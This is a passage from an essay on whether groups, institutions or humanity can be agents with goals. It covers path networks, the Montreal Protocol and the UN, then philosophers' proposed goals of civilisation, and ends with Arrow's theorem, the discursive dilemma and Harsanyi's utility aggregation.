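Much of the case for group minds rests on what people can achieve together. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig examines such arguments, mainly those of Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010). One of their examples is the network of paths that students wear across a university lawn. Each walker compromises between the shortest route and the easiest, which is usually one where earlier walkers have flattened the grass. If worn paths are easy to see and the grass grows back quickly, the paths can come close to forming the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and the walkers appear to have solved it without any of them knowing what it was.

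Ludwig answers that nobody solved a problem. Solving a problem requires having it as a problem and trying to solve it, and neither the walkers nor the group did. Any network of paths would suit some goal, so if suiting a goal were enough, the walkers would have solved a problem no matter where they walked. The usefulness of the paths doesn't show that anyone solved a problem either. Ludwig points out that a man who finds a treasure chest on his walk has not solved the problem of paying off his mortgage.

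In another case, the participants do share a task. Each person in a network picks a colour, and together they try to ensure that no two neighbours have the same one. Groups usually succeeded, and they were quicker when people could see only their immediate neighbours' colours. A single person solving this problem would have had to plan and backtrack, so Theiner and colleagues credit the group with a capacity of that kind. Ludwig compares this to lifting a piano. A man who lifted a piano alone would have to be extraordinarily strong, but when six people lift it, there is no seventh thing with that strength. "We lifted the piano" means that the piano went up in one event that each of us helped to bring about. In the same way, "we solved the puzzle" means that each of us contributed to the solution.

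Ludwig's argument is a good reply to anyone who infers from humanity's achievements that humanity is an agent. "People eradicated smallpox" could be true in the same way as "we lifted the piano", without humanity being an agent. But the argument does not rule out group agents. Ludwig accepts that a system made of many thinkers could in principle be a thinker itself, and he mostly sets aside List and Pettit's argument based on decision procedures.

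A speaker at the Collective Intentionality Conference in 2020 suggested another reply to Ludwig. Biologists can say that a wasp digs a burrow in order to lay her eggs without claiming that she has intentions. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha thinks such talk describes a weaker but real kind of agency, and perhaps institutions have that kind too. This may be right, but it relies on the looser tests for having a goal, and a society that passes one of those might still be unable to deliberate or make a promise.

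### Self-organisation and self-governance

If results cannot show whether a group is an agent, we have to look at how it produces them. *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (Ismael, 2010) gives the example of a ship whose crew steers by a map, which it calls self-governance. Some of the crew take readings, others plot the ship's position, and the officers compare it with the destination and issue orders. The orders move the ship, which changes the next readings. Nobody on board needs to understand the whole operation, because the information is combined on the map and turned into a plan there.

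A termite colony builds elaborate structures without anything like the map. Each termite responds to its immediate surroundings, and order emerges from their interactions. This is self-organisation, and Ismael lists free markets, schools of fish and anarchic societies as pure examples. Centrally controlled economies and armies under a single command are self-governing, though they also leave much to self-organisation.

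Prices combine information from everyone who trades, but that may not give a market a map. Ismael's account of slime moulds suggests why. When food is scarce, the mould's cells release a chemical and move towards wherever it is most concentrated, so they gather without a leader. The chemical carries information about the whole mould, but nothing combines it with a stored plan or compares it with a destination. A price seems to work similarly. Traders compare it with their own plans, but nobody compares it with a plan for the market.

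Ismael argues that a self-organising system responds to a given stimulus in a more or less fixed way that changes only slowly, while a self-governing system can vary its response from moment to moment, depending on what it has already done and what it is trying to achieve. Her claim that self-organising systems are regular and predictable fits ants better than markets, because traders are themselves self-governing and can all suddenly change their minds, although the market itself has not revised a plan when they do.

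Whether a group has central control also affects how outsiders can influence it. Legislators who want Walmart to stop selling bullets can order its central office to remove them and leave the details to its managers. A free market has no central office, so changing what it does means changing conditions for a great many people. Ismael thinks the lack of central control also explains why guerrilla armies are so hard to defeat. A group can therefore be very effective without being self-governing.

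### The case for humanity

The boldest claim of group agency is Ord's claim about humanity, which Sandberg quotes. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining power but still lacks wisdom and patience, and the agent he has in mind includes "all of us over all time". He allows that humanity's virtues and vices might matter morally in their own right, or that talking about them might just be a useful way to find weaknesses and suggest remedies. On the second reading, humanity need not be an agent.

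Sandberg takes the stronger reading seriously and considers an objection to it from historical laws. In 1872, the writer Winwood Reade wrote that an individual man is an enigma but "as a whole he is a mathematical problem". Gas molecules collide in complicated ways, yet the pressure of the gas follows simple laws because the details average out. If history works like this, humanity's path depends on laws of economics or ecology regardless of what anyone intends, and it makes no sense to say that humanity chose it.

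Sandberg replies that in history the details do not always average out. He draws on Karl Popper's argument that ideas shape history and that nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. An earthquake probably begins when a single crystal grain slips and makes its neighbours slip too. Similarly, the 1944 Bretton Woods meeting, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, depended on who attended and on a fair amount of chance. Such examples count against strict historical laws, and so answer an objection to treating humanity as an agent. But they do not show that humanity makes choices, since a single grain can set off an earthquake without the fault line being an agent.

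The opposite worry is that history is a heap of accidents, with too little order for any agent to exist. Sandberg answers that people build institutions, such as the medieval Catholic Church, that reduce uncertainty and coordinate action for centuries. This is a better argument for agency because institutions can deliberate, but it supports the Church's agency more directly than that of the civilisation around it.

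He is also doubtful about markets. Self-interested trade may bring about general prosperity, but only through each trader making the best of what the others do, and the market never reflects on the result. Whether a market can be virtuous depends on the theory of group virtue. One theory requires only stable good behaviour, which a market could achieve. Another, based on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work, requires members to commit themselves to an end because it is good, and people do not do this simply by trading.

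Sandberg concludes that humanity's autonomy is currently questionable. An autonomous agent controls what it does through rational reflection. Humanity, however, consists largely of states with no authority above them, and its institutions cannot control what they do collectively. He thinks this could change, perhaps with help from AI systems that coordinate people, and points to treaties and courts that have sometimes achieved global change. More coordination would not guarantee a better goal. Sandberg notes that a world order unified enough to act on global risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, might still be "profoundly unvirtuous".

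### Testing the Montreal Protocol

Sandberg's list includes the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It is probably the best case for the claim that humanity can act as a unit, because every member state of the United Nations has joined it.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet the basic conditions for agency well. They have a goal, protecting the ozone layer, and expert panels report to them on its condition at least every four years. They also adjust their actions. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of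 the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

This arrangement looks like Ismael's ship. The panels take the readings, the parties compare them with a target and set new limits, and national governments carry out those limits, which changes what the panels measure next. The regular meeting of the parties also gives the group the kind of voice Pettit requires. A two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, even for countries that voted against. Unlike the beach rescuers, who had no such procedure, the parties could say in advance how they would decide if the ozone layer recovered more slowly than expected.

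It is much less clear that the agent is humanity. The members are states, and most people who bought a refrigerator without CFCs did not know they were contributing to a global plan. By Pettit's standard, a person who does not foresee contributing to a group's performance is not acting as one of its members. The group's purposes are also narrow. In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. This suggests that the group can revise its aims. But the parties have no authority over carbon dioxide from power stations, and governments that cooperated closely on ozone have made much slower progress there. If the agent were humanity, this difference would need explaining. It is simpler to say that states created a group agent to control one family of chemicals.

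### A company, a state, the United Nations, a market and humanity

A typical company is easy to classify as an agent. Its board can set goals, its managers use accounts and sales reports to see how it is doing, and its staff carry out decisions that many of them would not have made. It can also sign a contract and keep to it after everyone who negotiated it has left. We should infer the company's aims from what it decides when they conflict, such as whether it recalls a profitable but dangerous product, and not conclude that it aims at its staff's happiness because they are happy.

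States usually qualify too, and Pettit counts them as group agents. It is harder to say when a state's decision is also an act of its society. In a reply to the question *Is it legitimate to talk about "society" as an agent* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Pogge says that a society can act when it has a widely recognised decision procedure. Danish society can decline to recognise polygamous marriages, for example, because Danes accept a procedure for making marriage law. Pogge is wary of looser remarks about what society approves or condemns. No such procedure decided that Danish society frowns on boasting, so someone who says it does is probably just summarising what many Danes think. Even the state may stop being a single agent during a civil war in which two governments claim to speak for the country.

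The United Nations is a borderline case of an agent. It has stated purposes, a great deal of information and a Security Council whose decisions can bind all its members. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions within a week. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a resolution that deplored the invasion. The UN therefore acts reliably only when none of the five permanent members objects. Its Secretary-General speaks for it but cannot set its policy, and it depends on member states for troops. It seems fair to call the UN an agent for some purposes, such as running a peacekeeping mission that the Council has approved, but not for keeping the peace in general.

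A market fails nearly every condition for agency, even when it adjusts very well to shocks. The company that runs a stock exchange can suspend trading or change the exchange's rules, but the company is then the agent. The people who buy and sell there have not authorised anyone to decide what their trades should achieve.

People can deliberate, and some do so through institutions, but humanity has no procedure that most people recognise as settling what it will do, and nobody can make a promise on its behalf. Ord's version is even harder to defend as a literal group agent, because people who are dead or not yet born cannot go along with a decision made today. If humanity ever gave some body the authority to set common goals, we could ask whether human wellbeing was one of them. For now, the claim that civilisation aims at human wellbeing has to be about where the whole process tends, and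 anyone who makes it has to specify what state of human life would count as reaching that goal.

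## Stating which goal is meant: happiness or something else

We next need to state the goal precisely enough that civilisation could fail to reach it. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have proposed happiness, the development of human abilities, freedom and unity. Several of them believed that God or nature had chosen the goal, so we also need to check how much of each argument holds without that belief.

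When stating a goal, people often confuse what a process serves with what would make it worthwhile. A school may keep its funding because it looks after children while their parents work, but be worthwhile because the children learn to read. We can't work out what is valuable about the school from evidence about its funding, or explain why the council keeps paying by arguing that reading is valuable.

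### Happiness as God's purpose

Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that the happiness of mankind "seems to have been the original purpose intended by the Author of nature". He thought no other purpose was worthy of a perfectly wise and good God, and he added that the works of nature all seem intended to promote happiness and prevent misery.

On this view the goal belongs to God and not to society. Smith compares people to the wheels of a watch, which are adjusted to show the hour although only the watchmaker intends this. When people's natural feelings lead them to do what is good for society, he says, we wrongly credit human reason with what is really "the wisdom of God".

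In Smith's account, God's purpose is also wider than human wellbeing. In a chapter on universal benevolence, Smith says that God maintains the greatest possible quantity of happiness in the universe at all times. Smith compares a person struck by misfortune to a soldier whose general has sent him to a post he will not return from. By the same reasoning, God might sacrifice all of humanity for the good of other beings. Smith treats every disaster as necessary for the good of the whole, so no historical evidence could show that he was wrong.

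Smith's account of how society works depends less on God. He describes a poor man's son who envies the rich and works all his life for a palace and servants. In old age the man discovers that wealth does no more for his peace of mind than the gadgets some people carry in their pockets. Smith thinks this mistake is useful, because it "keeps in continual motion the industry of mankind". It led people to farm the land, found cities and improve the sciences. It also feeds the poor, because a landlord can eat no more than a peasant and gives the rest of his harvest to the people who cook, build and make trinkets for him. Smith says an "invisible hand" leads the rich to share out the necessities of life almost as if everyone owned an equal piece of land.

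AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Religion* (2020) argues that when Smith says God designed some feature of human nature, he nearly always also gives an ordinary explanation that an atheist could accept. This seems right about the landlord, but the ordinary explanation there accounts only for a larger population. Ambition makes people work harder, the work produces more food, and the landlord's spending feeds more people. Smith doesn't claim these people are happier than their ancestors, and he says a beggar sunning himself by the road already has the security that kings fight for. To conclude that happiness has grown, we would have to assume that most lives are good and that the goal is total happiness rather than the average.

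Even the claim about food is doubtful. A landlord who has eaten enough can turn his wheat fields into a deer park, and then there is no harvest to share.

Without God, survival looks like a better candidate for the goal of the process. Smith calls self-preservation and the propagation of the species "the great ends which nature seems to have proposed" for all animals. AdamSmithWorks describes many of his explanations as early steps towards evolutionary ones, since he often argues that a society would collapse without some feature of human nature. But a trait that helps a society survive can still make the people who have it miserable. The ambition of the poor man's son, for example, makes him miserable even though it helps increase the harvest.

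Smith also writes that people value constitutions only so far as they promote the happiness of those who live under them: "This is their sole use ..." But he doesn't think reformers usually act to make people happier. A man who campaigns for better roads seldom does it out of sympathy for carters, and more likely does it because he enjoys seeing a great system run smoothly. Smith gives Peter the Great as an example of someone with plenty of public spirit and very little humanity. A reader can therefore judge governments by the happiness they produce without believing that God, ministers or landlords are aiming at it.

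### A different happiness for each people

The German philosopher and clergyman Johann Gottfried Herder also made happiness central to human life, but he denied that history progresses towards it. In a 1774 book on the philosophy of history, he attacked the "fashionable judgments of our century" about the virtues and happiness of distant nations. He wrote that each nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as every ball has its centre of gravity.

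In his later *Ideas on the Philosophy of the History of Humanity* (1784–1791), Herder describes human culture as a tradition of raising people to "some form of happiness and way of life", and says this tradition is as universal as the human race. He therefore thought Europeans were merely vain when they tried to impose their arts and sciences on other continents.

Part of his argument is religious. He says that only the Creator can see how all the nations fit together, and he could not believe that God had made earlier generations merely as a means to later ones. He also has a good point about comparison that doesn't depend on belief in God. A reindeer herder and a clerk in Paris want different things from life, so we can't show that the clerk is happier by listing what the clerk owns.

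This point is a problem for anyone who claims that civilisation aims at happiness. If there is no common measure, nobody can say whether the world as a whole has moved towards the goal. A survey like the Cantril ladder partly gets round this, because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards. The goal could then be that every people lives well by its own standards. In that case, if a rich country conquers a poor one and destroys a way of life that the conquered people valued, civilisation has moved away from its goal, even if their incomes go up.

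### Kant's alternative

Immanuel Kant, who had taught Herder, proposed a different goal in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Like Smith, he thought that people pursuing their own aims unknowingly advance a further purpose. For Kant, that purpose was the full development of human abilities, above all reason. He thought this required a just constitution within each state and lawful relations between states, which he called "a universal, cosmopolitan condition".

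Kant starts from the premise that every natural capacity of a creature is meant to develop fully at some time. Human reason needs many generations to do so because a single life is too short. His third proposition is that nature wanted people to enjoy no happiness or perfection except what they had created through their own reason. His evidence is that nature is thrifty and gave human beings only hands and a mind, not the bull's horns or the lion's claws. Nature seemed to him to care less about people living well than about their making themselves worthy of living well. He found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last would live in, but thought this unavoidable if individuals die and only the species lasts.

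Kant also thought that rivalry makes people develop their talents. They need company, but each wants to get their own way, and the resulting rivalry drives them out of idleness. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, whereas a tree standing alone grows crooked. Without rivalry, he thought, people would live as contentedly as the sheep they herded, and their talents would never develop.

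How literally Kant meant all this is unclear. Guyer (2012) remarks in *Nature, Freedom, and Happiness* that the essay's opening never clearly explains why Kant sets out the propositions. The essay's title and ending suggest that he was offering an idea that might help a historian find order in events, rather than reporting a plan he had discovered.

Taken literally, Kant's argument fails unless nature has purposes. Some cave fish begin to grow eyes that never develop fully, and evolution gives us no reason to expect that every capacity will. Kant replies that if ours didn't, our abilities would be pointless and nature would have made man "a contemptible plaything". This explains why we might dislike that possibility, but it isn't evidence against it. The remaining idea is that rivalry develops people's skills and eventually pushes them to accept laws. Historians could test this, but it implies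 nothing about whether people become happier.

### The contented islanders

Kant attacked Herder's view of happiness in a November 1785 review that Sikka (2020), in *On the Value of Happiness*, calls "highly unsympathetic". He imagined the people of Tahiti living in peaceful idleness for thousands of centuries, never visited by more civilised nations. He asked whether anyone could then explain why they existed at all, and whether it would not have been just as good to fill the island with happy sheep and cattle. The website Theories of Race suggests that Herder's willingness to accept that human life has no higher end provoked Kant.

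Kant's question about what would make the islanders' lives worthwhile is a serious challenge to simple hedonism. If pleasure is all that matters, a herd of sheep with as much pleasure would do just as well. An objective-list theorist can answer that the islanders have friendship and knowledge and the sheep don't. Herder could have given a similar answer, because he tied happiness to a whole way of life. The example also misdescribes Tahitians as merely enjoying themselves. Tupaia, a priest and navigator who joined James Cook's ship in Tahiti in 1769, helped to make a chart of dozens of islands across a huge area of the Pacific.

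Kant then suggested that the true end of Providence might be ever-growing activity and culture, rather than each person's own idea of happiness. This moves from a claim about what is worthwhile to a claim about what purpose history serves. Even if he was right that a contented, idle life has little value, history would have a better purpose only if somebody wise were arranging it. If nobody is, the islanders could remain content and idle for as long as their food lasted.

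### Freedom and the blank pages of history

In *Philosophy of History*, lectures he gave in Berlin between 1822 and 1831, Hegel named freedom, rather than happiness, as the goal of history. He thought a historian had to name a goal because the idea of development alone gives no reason to rank one form of society above another. He described world history as the gradual development of "the consciousness of Freedom". He said that people in the ancient East knew only that one person, the ruler, was free, that the Greeks and Romans knew that some were free, and that the Christian peoples of northern Europe came to know that all human beings are.

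Happiness has little part in Hegel's account of history. Even the great leaders who moved history forward were not happy: Alexander died young, assassins killed Caesar, and Napoleon died in exile. Hegel famously called periods of happiness blank pages in world history, because they lack the conflict that drives development.

The remark is partly about what historians write down. A chronicler would find very little to record in a village with two hundred years of good harvests, yet most of the people who lived there may have lived well. Hegel made the stronger claim that happy periods contribute nothing to history's purpose. But if people are trying to live well, we should expect most of the upheaval to happen when life is bad, just as a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. Blank pages would then be a sign that nothing needed correcting.

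Hegel framed his inquiry around "the ultimate purpose of the world", and he believed that reason governs the world. He called history a slaughter-bench on which the happiness of peoples has been sacrificed, and asked what final purpose these sacrifices had served, which assumes that they served one. Someone who doesn't share his belief can still ask whether legal freedom has spread, and point to the abolition of slavery. But Christian Europeans built the slave plantations of the Americas long after, on Hegel's account, they had learned that everyone is free. Hegel allowed that applying this principle would take a long time, but unless he says how long, his claim is difficult to test.

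### A society with no feelings of its own

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer concluded in favour of happiness without relying on God. In *The Social Organism* (1860), he begins with the saying that "constitutions are not made, but grow". He compares a society to a living body because both start small, become more complex as they grow, consist of parts that depend on one another and outlive the units they are made of. Nobody planned the division of labour in either.

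Spencer then points out that an animal's feeling is concentrated in its nervous system, so it makes sense for the other parts to serve that one, whereas in a society every member can feel and "the community as a whole has no corporate consciousness". He concludes that it is never right to sacrifice citizens' welfare to some supposed benefit of the state, and that people should maintain the state only for its citizens' sake.

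The argument needs only two premises: that only something with feelings can be well or badly off, and that a society has no feelings apart from those of its members. Both are plausible, and neither depends on the comparison with a body. That is an advantage, because people could use the comparison to support almost any politics. Spencer's friend, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, pointed out that a body has a brain that commands the rest of it, which suggests that a society needs a strong government.

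Spencer's conclusion is about what would make a state worthwhile, and it doesn't show that states or societies actually serve their members. A sugar plantation, like a society, had no feelings of its own, but it ran for its owner's profit and terribly harmed the slaves who worked on it. Spencer's argument can explain why that was wrong, but not why it lasted so long.

Offer (2019), in *Social Solidarity and Herbert Spencer*, argues that Spencer's citizens are conscious of themselves as members of society. Readers have often taken them to be purely selfish, which Offer blames partly on the sociologist Émile Durkheim. If Offer is right, a state that exists for its citizens may have to do more than protect their private comforts, because they also care about one another.

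### Unity in place of happiness

In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud (1930) argues that people want happiness above all, but that civilisation aims at something else. He says we can't give up the programme of becoming happy, even though it "cannot be fulfilled" because our bodies decay, nature can destroy us, and other people make us suffer. The urge towards happiness still comes first in an individual's development. In the development of civilisation, he puts most weight on "the aim of creating a unity out of the individual human beings", while happiness remains an aim but is "pushed into the background".

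His explanation is that people cannot live together without holding back much of their sexuality and aggression. A child first restrains its aggression for fear of losing its parents' love. Later the child takes over their authority as its own conscience and turns the aggression against itself, which it feels as guilt. As the community becomes larger and closer, it requires more restraint and its members feel guiltier, giving up some of their happiness in exchange for security.

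The restraints could exist for the members' own protection, in which case unity would only be a means. Freud himself says that people's institutions serve to protect them against nature and to regulate their relations with one another. He relies on Eros to make unity the aim. Eros is a drive he thinks binds individuals into families, then peoples and nations, and finally all of humanity. He admits that he doesn't know why this has to happen.

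Freud lived in Vienna, the capital of an empire of many peoples that broke up into several states in 1918, which was awkward for his theory that civilisation's goal is unity. He could explain the break-up by a destructive drive that works against Eros. But a theory with one drive for joining together and another for falling apart can explain either outcome, so it gives us no way to find out whether unity is the goal. Without the drives, a more modest claim remains, that people give up some happiness to live in large groups. This may well be true even if they gain more than they lose.

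Freud said he did not intend to judge the value of civilisation, and he suspected that such judgements merely follow people's wishes. He therefore left open whether unity would be worth the guilt.

### Durkheim's test

Freud gave no figures for how much happiness people lose because of civilisation. Durkheim had tried to find some almost forty years earlier, in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893). The first chapter of Book II examines a theory he attributes to economists, that people specialise to produce more and want to produce more because it will make them happier.

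One of his arguments against this theory is that people can only enjoy so much. Pleasure comes from moderate stimulation, and too much is tiring or painful. A fairly simple society could therefore give its members all the happiness they were capable of. If people specialised because they wanted to be happier, they would have stopped specialising long ago.

This argument is about a limit on how happy someone can be at a given moment, not on how long they live. Specialised doctors and engineers can keep alive a child who would otherwise have died at three, and sixty more years of moderate happiness are a large gain for that child. So parents would have a reason to want such specialists even if nobody became more cheerful.

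Durkheim's other argument uses suicide rates. He reasons that the best evidence that life is generally good is that most people prefer it to death, so a rise in suicide probably means that average happiness has fallen. He reports that suicide was most common in the parts of Europe where industry, science and the arts were most advanced, such as France and Germany, and rarer in Spain, Portugal and Russia. It was also more common in cities than in the countryside, and it had increased during the nineteenth century while specialisation was speeding up. He thinks progress can't be adding much to happiness if happiness falls while progress is at its fastest, though he doesn't conclude that specialisation causes suicide.

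One weakness of this evidence is that suicide is rare, so the suicide rate may reveal very little about average happiness. Suppose yearly suicides in a population of a million rise from 100 to 200. This is terrible for those people and their families, but most of the remaining 999,800 could be happier than before. Durkheim assumes that whatever drives some people to suicide also makes everyone else a little unhappier, and he would need separate evidence for that.

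The comparison between countries is also unreliable. An official in a devout village had reason to record a suicide as an accident, while cities were more likely to have doctors and clerks who recorded suicides correctly. Durkheim admits that England didn't fit the pattern, and says its suicide statistics were poor. This is a large exception, because England was one of the most industrialised countries in the world.

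He knew that suicide also occurred in simpler societies, where old people or widows sometimes killed themselves because custom required it. He set these cases aside as acts of duty rather than despair, which is reasonable if suicide is supposed to measure unhappiness. But nobody had good figures for suicides of despair in those societies, so he couldn't show that they were rarer there.

Durkheim's later work gives another reason for caution. In *Suicide* (1897), he found that suicide rates often fall during wars and political crises, and argued that shared danger draws people together. Yet few people would say that people are happier in wartime. Suicide rates have also fallen a lot since the 1980s in countries such as Denmark and Hungary, while work there has kept becoming more specialised.

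Durkheim's figures are evidence of what specialisation gives people, but even perfect figures would be only weak evidence of why people specialise. The poor man's son in Smith's example works because he expects to be happy, and he is disappointed. If millions of people make the same mistake, the wish for happiness can drive specialisation for centuries without making anyone happier.

Durkheim's own explanation, in the next chapter, doesn't rely on the wish for happiness. He argues that specialisation grows when more people live closer together and interact more. Competition becomes fiercer, and people avoid it by taking up different trades. A shoemaker doesn't have to compete with a hatter, so both can make a living in the same street. If this is right, specialisation serves to let many people live side by side. In a later book on method, he insists more generally that showing what a practice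 is useful for doesn't explain how it arose.

### Stating the goal for one island

Suppose 1,000 people live on an island, where each family fishes and grows its own food. They live for 45 years on average and rate their lives at 7 out of 10. A century later the island has 3,000 people, who work in specialised trades and live for 70 years on average. The island now has a school and a court and belongs to a large republic. The average rating is still 7, but suicides have risen from one every ten years to one a year.

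If the goal was average happiness at a given time, the island has made no progress. If it was total happiness, it has tripled, from 7,000 to 21,000. If it was happiness over a whole life, measured as the rating multiplied by the years lived, it has risen from 315 to 490. Kant would point to the school and the court, and Freud to the union with the republic. Durkheim would notice that suicides per person have more than tripled. Hegel would ask whether every islander is free under the law, and Herder would ask whether the islanders still have a way of life they recognise as their own.

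Most of these quantities rose together, so we can't tell from the island's history which of them the process serves. We need cases where they move in different directions. For example, the republic might move the fishing families to a port with much better schools, where they are miserable. If they gradually return to the coast, or stay and rebuild their old life in the port, and something similar happens after other shocks, happiness fits the record better than Kant's goal, the development of abilities. If they remain miserable for generations while the schools produce excellent engineers, Kant's goal fits better.

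Someone who claims that the island aims at happiness could therefore predict that, after any shock, the average rating of everyone living there will return to 7 within twenty years. That prediction could turn out to be false.

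## Checking whether many people's aims can form one goal

The islanders might never agree on a goal such as an average rating of 7. Some may want longer lives, and others may want higher incomes or more time with their families. Anyone who says that civilisation pursues what its members want should therefore check that their aims can combine into one consistent goal. A group's aims can be inconsistent even when each member's aims are consistent.

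### A majority that contradicts itself

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow imagined a community of three voters who must choose between disarmament, a cold war and a hot war. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| Voter 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
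| Voter 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, voters 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war, and voters 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

If the community votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. Suppose it first chooses between disarmament and cold war, then between the winner and hot war. Disarmament wins the first vote, and hot war wins the second. If the community starts with cold war against hot war instead, it ends up with disarmament, so whoever sets the order can choose between hot war and disarmament. Arrow thought Congress had recently faced such a circle over federal aid to schools, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools.

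A community like this would also fail the feedback test, because it would have no stable state to settle in or return to. If it changed its policy whenever a majority preferred another one, it would go from disarmament to hot war, then to cold war, then back to disarmament, with two-thirds of voters in favour each time.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. His theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains the modern version, which shows that no such rule can meet five conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings people have, and it must always rank all the options without going round in a circle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. No single person may get their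 way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want. Finally, the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how its members rank those two.

The last condition is the least obvious. Arrow defended it with the example of a voting method that clubs often used, in which a voter's first choice out of four candidates gets 4 points, the second gets 3, and so on. Suppose two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y dies and the club counts again, with 3 points for a first choice, x and z tie on 7 points, even though no voter has changed their mind about x and z and all three ranked y below x.

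The proof is short for a group of two. Suppose Ann and Bob are ranking a clinic, a school and a road. Ann puts the clinic first, the school second and the road third, while Bob's order is school, road, clinic. They both prefer the school to the road, so the group must too. If the rule follows Ann's ranking of the clinic and the school, the group prefers the clinic to the school and the school to the road, so it must prefer the clinic to the road. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how Ann and Bob rank those two, so Ann must win whenever she prefers the clinic to the road and Bob prefers the road to the clinic. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that she wins on every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the rule follows Bob's ranking of the clinic and the school instead, he becomes the dictator by the same argument.

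The rule could instead rank two options as equal whenever Ann and Bob disagree about them. The clinic would then tie with both the school and the road, so the school and the road would have to tie with each other. But Ann and Bob both prefer the school to the road.

Some groups can still have consistent preferences under Arrow's theorem. The economist Duncan Black had shown in 1948 that majority voting produces them if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the line runs from peace to war, all of Arrow's voters fit this pattern except voter 3, who would most like to fight but would rather disarm than have a cold war.

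Someone might also avoid the theorem by saying that the goal doesn't depend on what people want. Arrow called this view Platonic and excluded it from his analysis. An objective-list theorist could say the goal is health and friendship, whatever people vote for. But we would still have to combine different people's wellbeing. If all we know is which outcomes are better or worse for each person, and not by how much, the theorem applies to those rankings as it does to votes.

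### Buchanan's objection

The American economist James Buchanan replied to Arrow in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that a society can be neither rational nor irrational. He argued that only individuals have ends, so complaining that society's preferences are inconsistent treats society as a being separate from its members. He wrote that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He even saw an advantage in shifting majorities, because people who lose one vote can hope to win the next.

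Buchanan later developed this view with the economist Gordon Tullock. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their 1962 book available on Econlib, they treat the individual as "the only real decision-maker" and decline to judge collective choices against a supposed social goal.

If Buchanan is right, the circle of votes is not a malfunction, because we have no more reason to expect consistent preferences from three voters as a group than from the people in a bread queue. But his view doesn't support the claim that civilisation has a goal, because it denies that there is anything for the goal to belong to. The three voters also still have to do something about the war, and whoever writes the agenda still decides what they do. Buchanan's objection is weakest for group agents such as companies, since a company that signs a contract to sell a factory and then votes to keep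 it can end up in court.

Buchanan thought that markets avoid Arrow's problem because people trade without making any collective choice. Some economists of the Austrian school, which favours free markets, concluded that Arrow's theorem counts against central planning but not markets. Denis argues in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2017) that they misread Arrow and have no good reason to exempt markets. Arrow himself presented voting and the market as the two main ways a capitalist democracy makes social choices.

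Buchanan's point holds for something like the price of bread, which a market can settle without anyone ranking whole societies. But anyone who says that the resulting society is the one people collectively prefer is ranking societies, and Arrow's question applies again. Arrow also observed that a market responds only to people's tastes for what they themselves consume. It doesn't respond to someone's wish for a more equal country or to the pleasure they get from a neighbour's lawn, because they can't buy either.

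### Consistent members with inconsistent judgements

Groups can contradict themselves about facts and reasons as well as preferences. Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the discursive dilemma, which helps explain why Pettit thinks a group agent needs more than majority voting. Suppose a council of three is deciding whether the city should build a water-treatment plant. They all agree that it should if and only if the river is making people ill and the city can afford the plant.

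| | Is the river making people ill? | Can the city afford a plant? | Should the city build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the council as a whole holds that the river is making people ill, that the city can afford a plant, that these are reason enough to build one, and that it shouldn't build one.

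The council could vote only on the reasons and accept what follows, but it would then build a plant that two of its three members oppose. If it instead voted only on the plant, it would refuse it, but would have no explanation to give residents that a majority of its members believe. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent views from members, gives them all an equal say, and settles every question in the same way from their answers to that question alone.

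A council can notice the contradiction and decide which judgement to give up. No body can do this for civilisation as a whole, and even organised bodies can leave contradictions unresolved for a long time. For years, the European Union subsidised tobacco growers while paying for campaigns against smoking. Someone who looked only at the subsidies would infer a very different goal from someone who looked only at the campaigns.

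### Adding up utilities

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, so a voter's slight preference counts the same as a strong one. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem by using people's choices between gambles to measure the strength of their preferences. For example, voter 1 likes disarmament best and hot war least, so we can give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. If voter 1 is indifferent between cold war for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of disarmament and a 10 per cent chance of hot war, cold war has a utility of 0.9.

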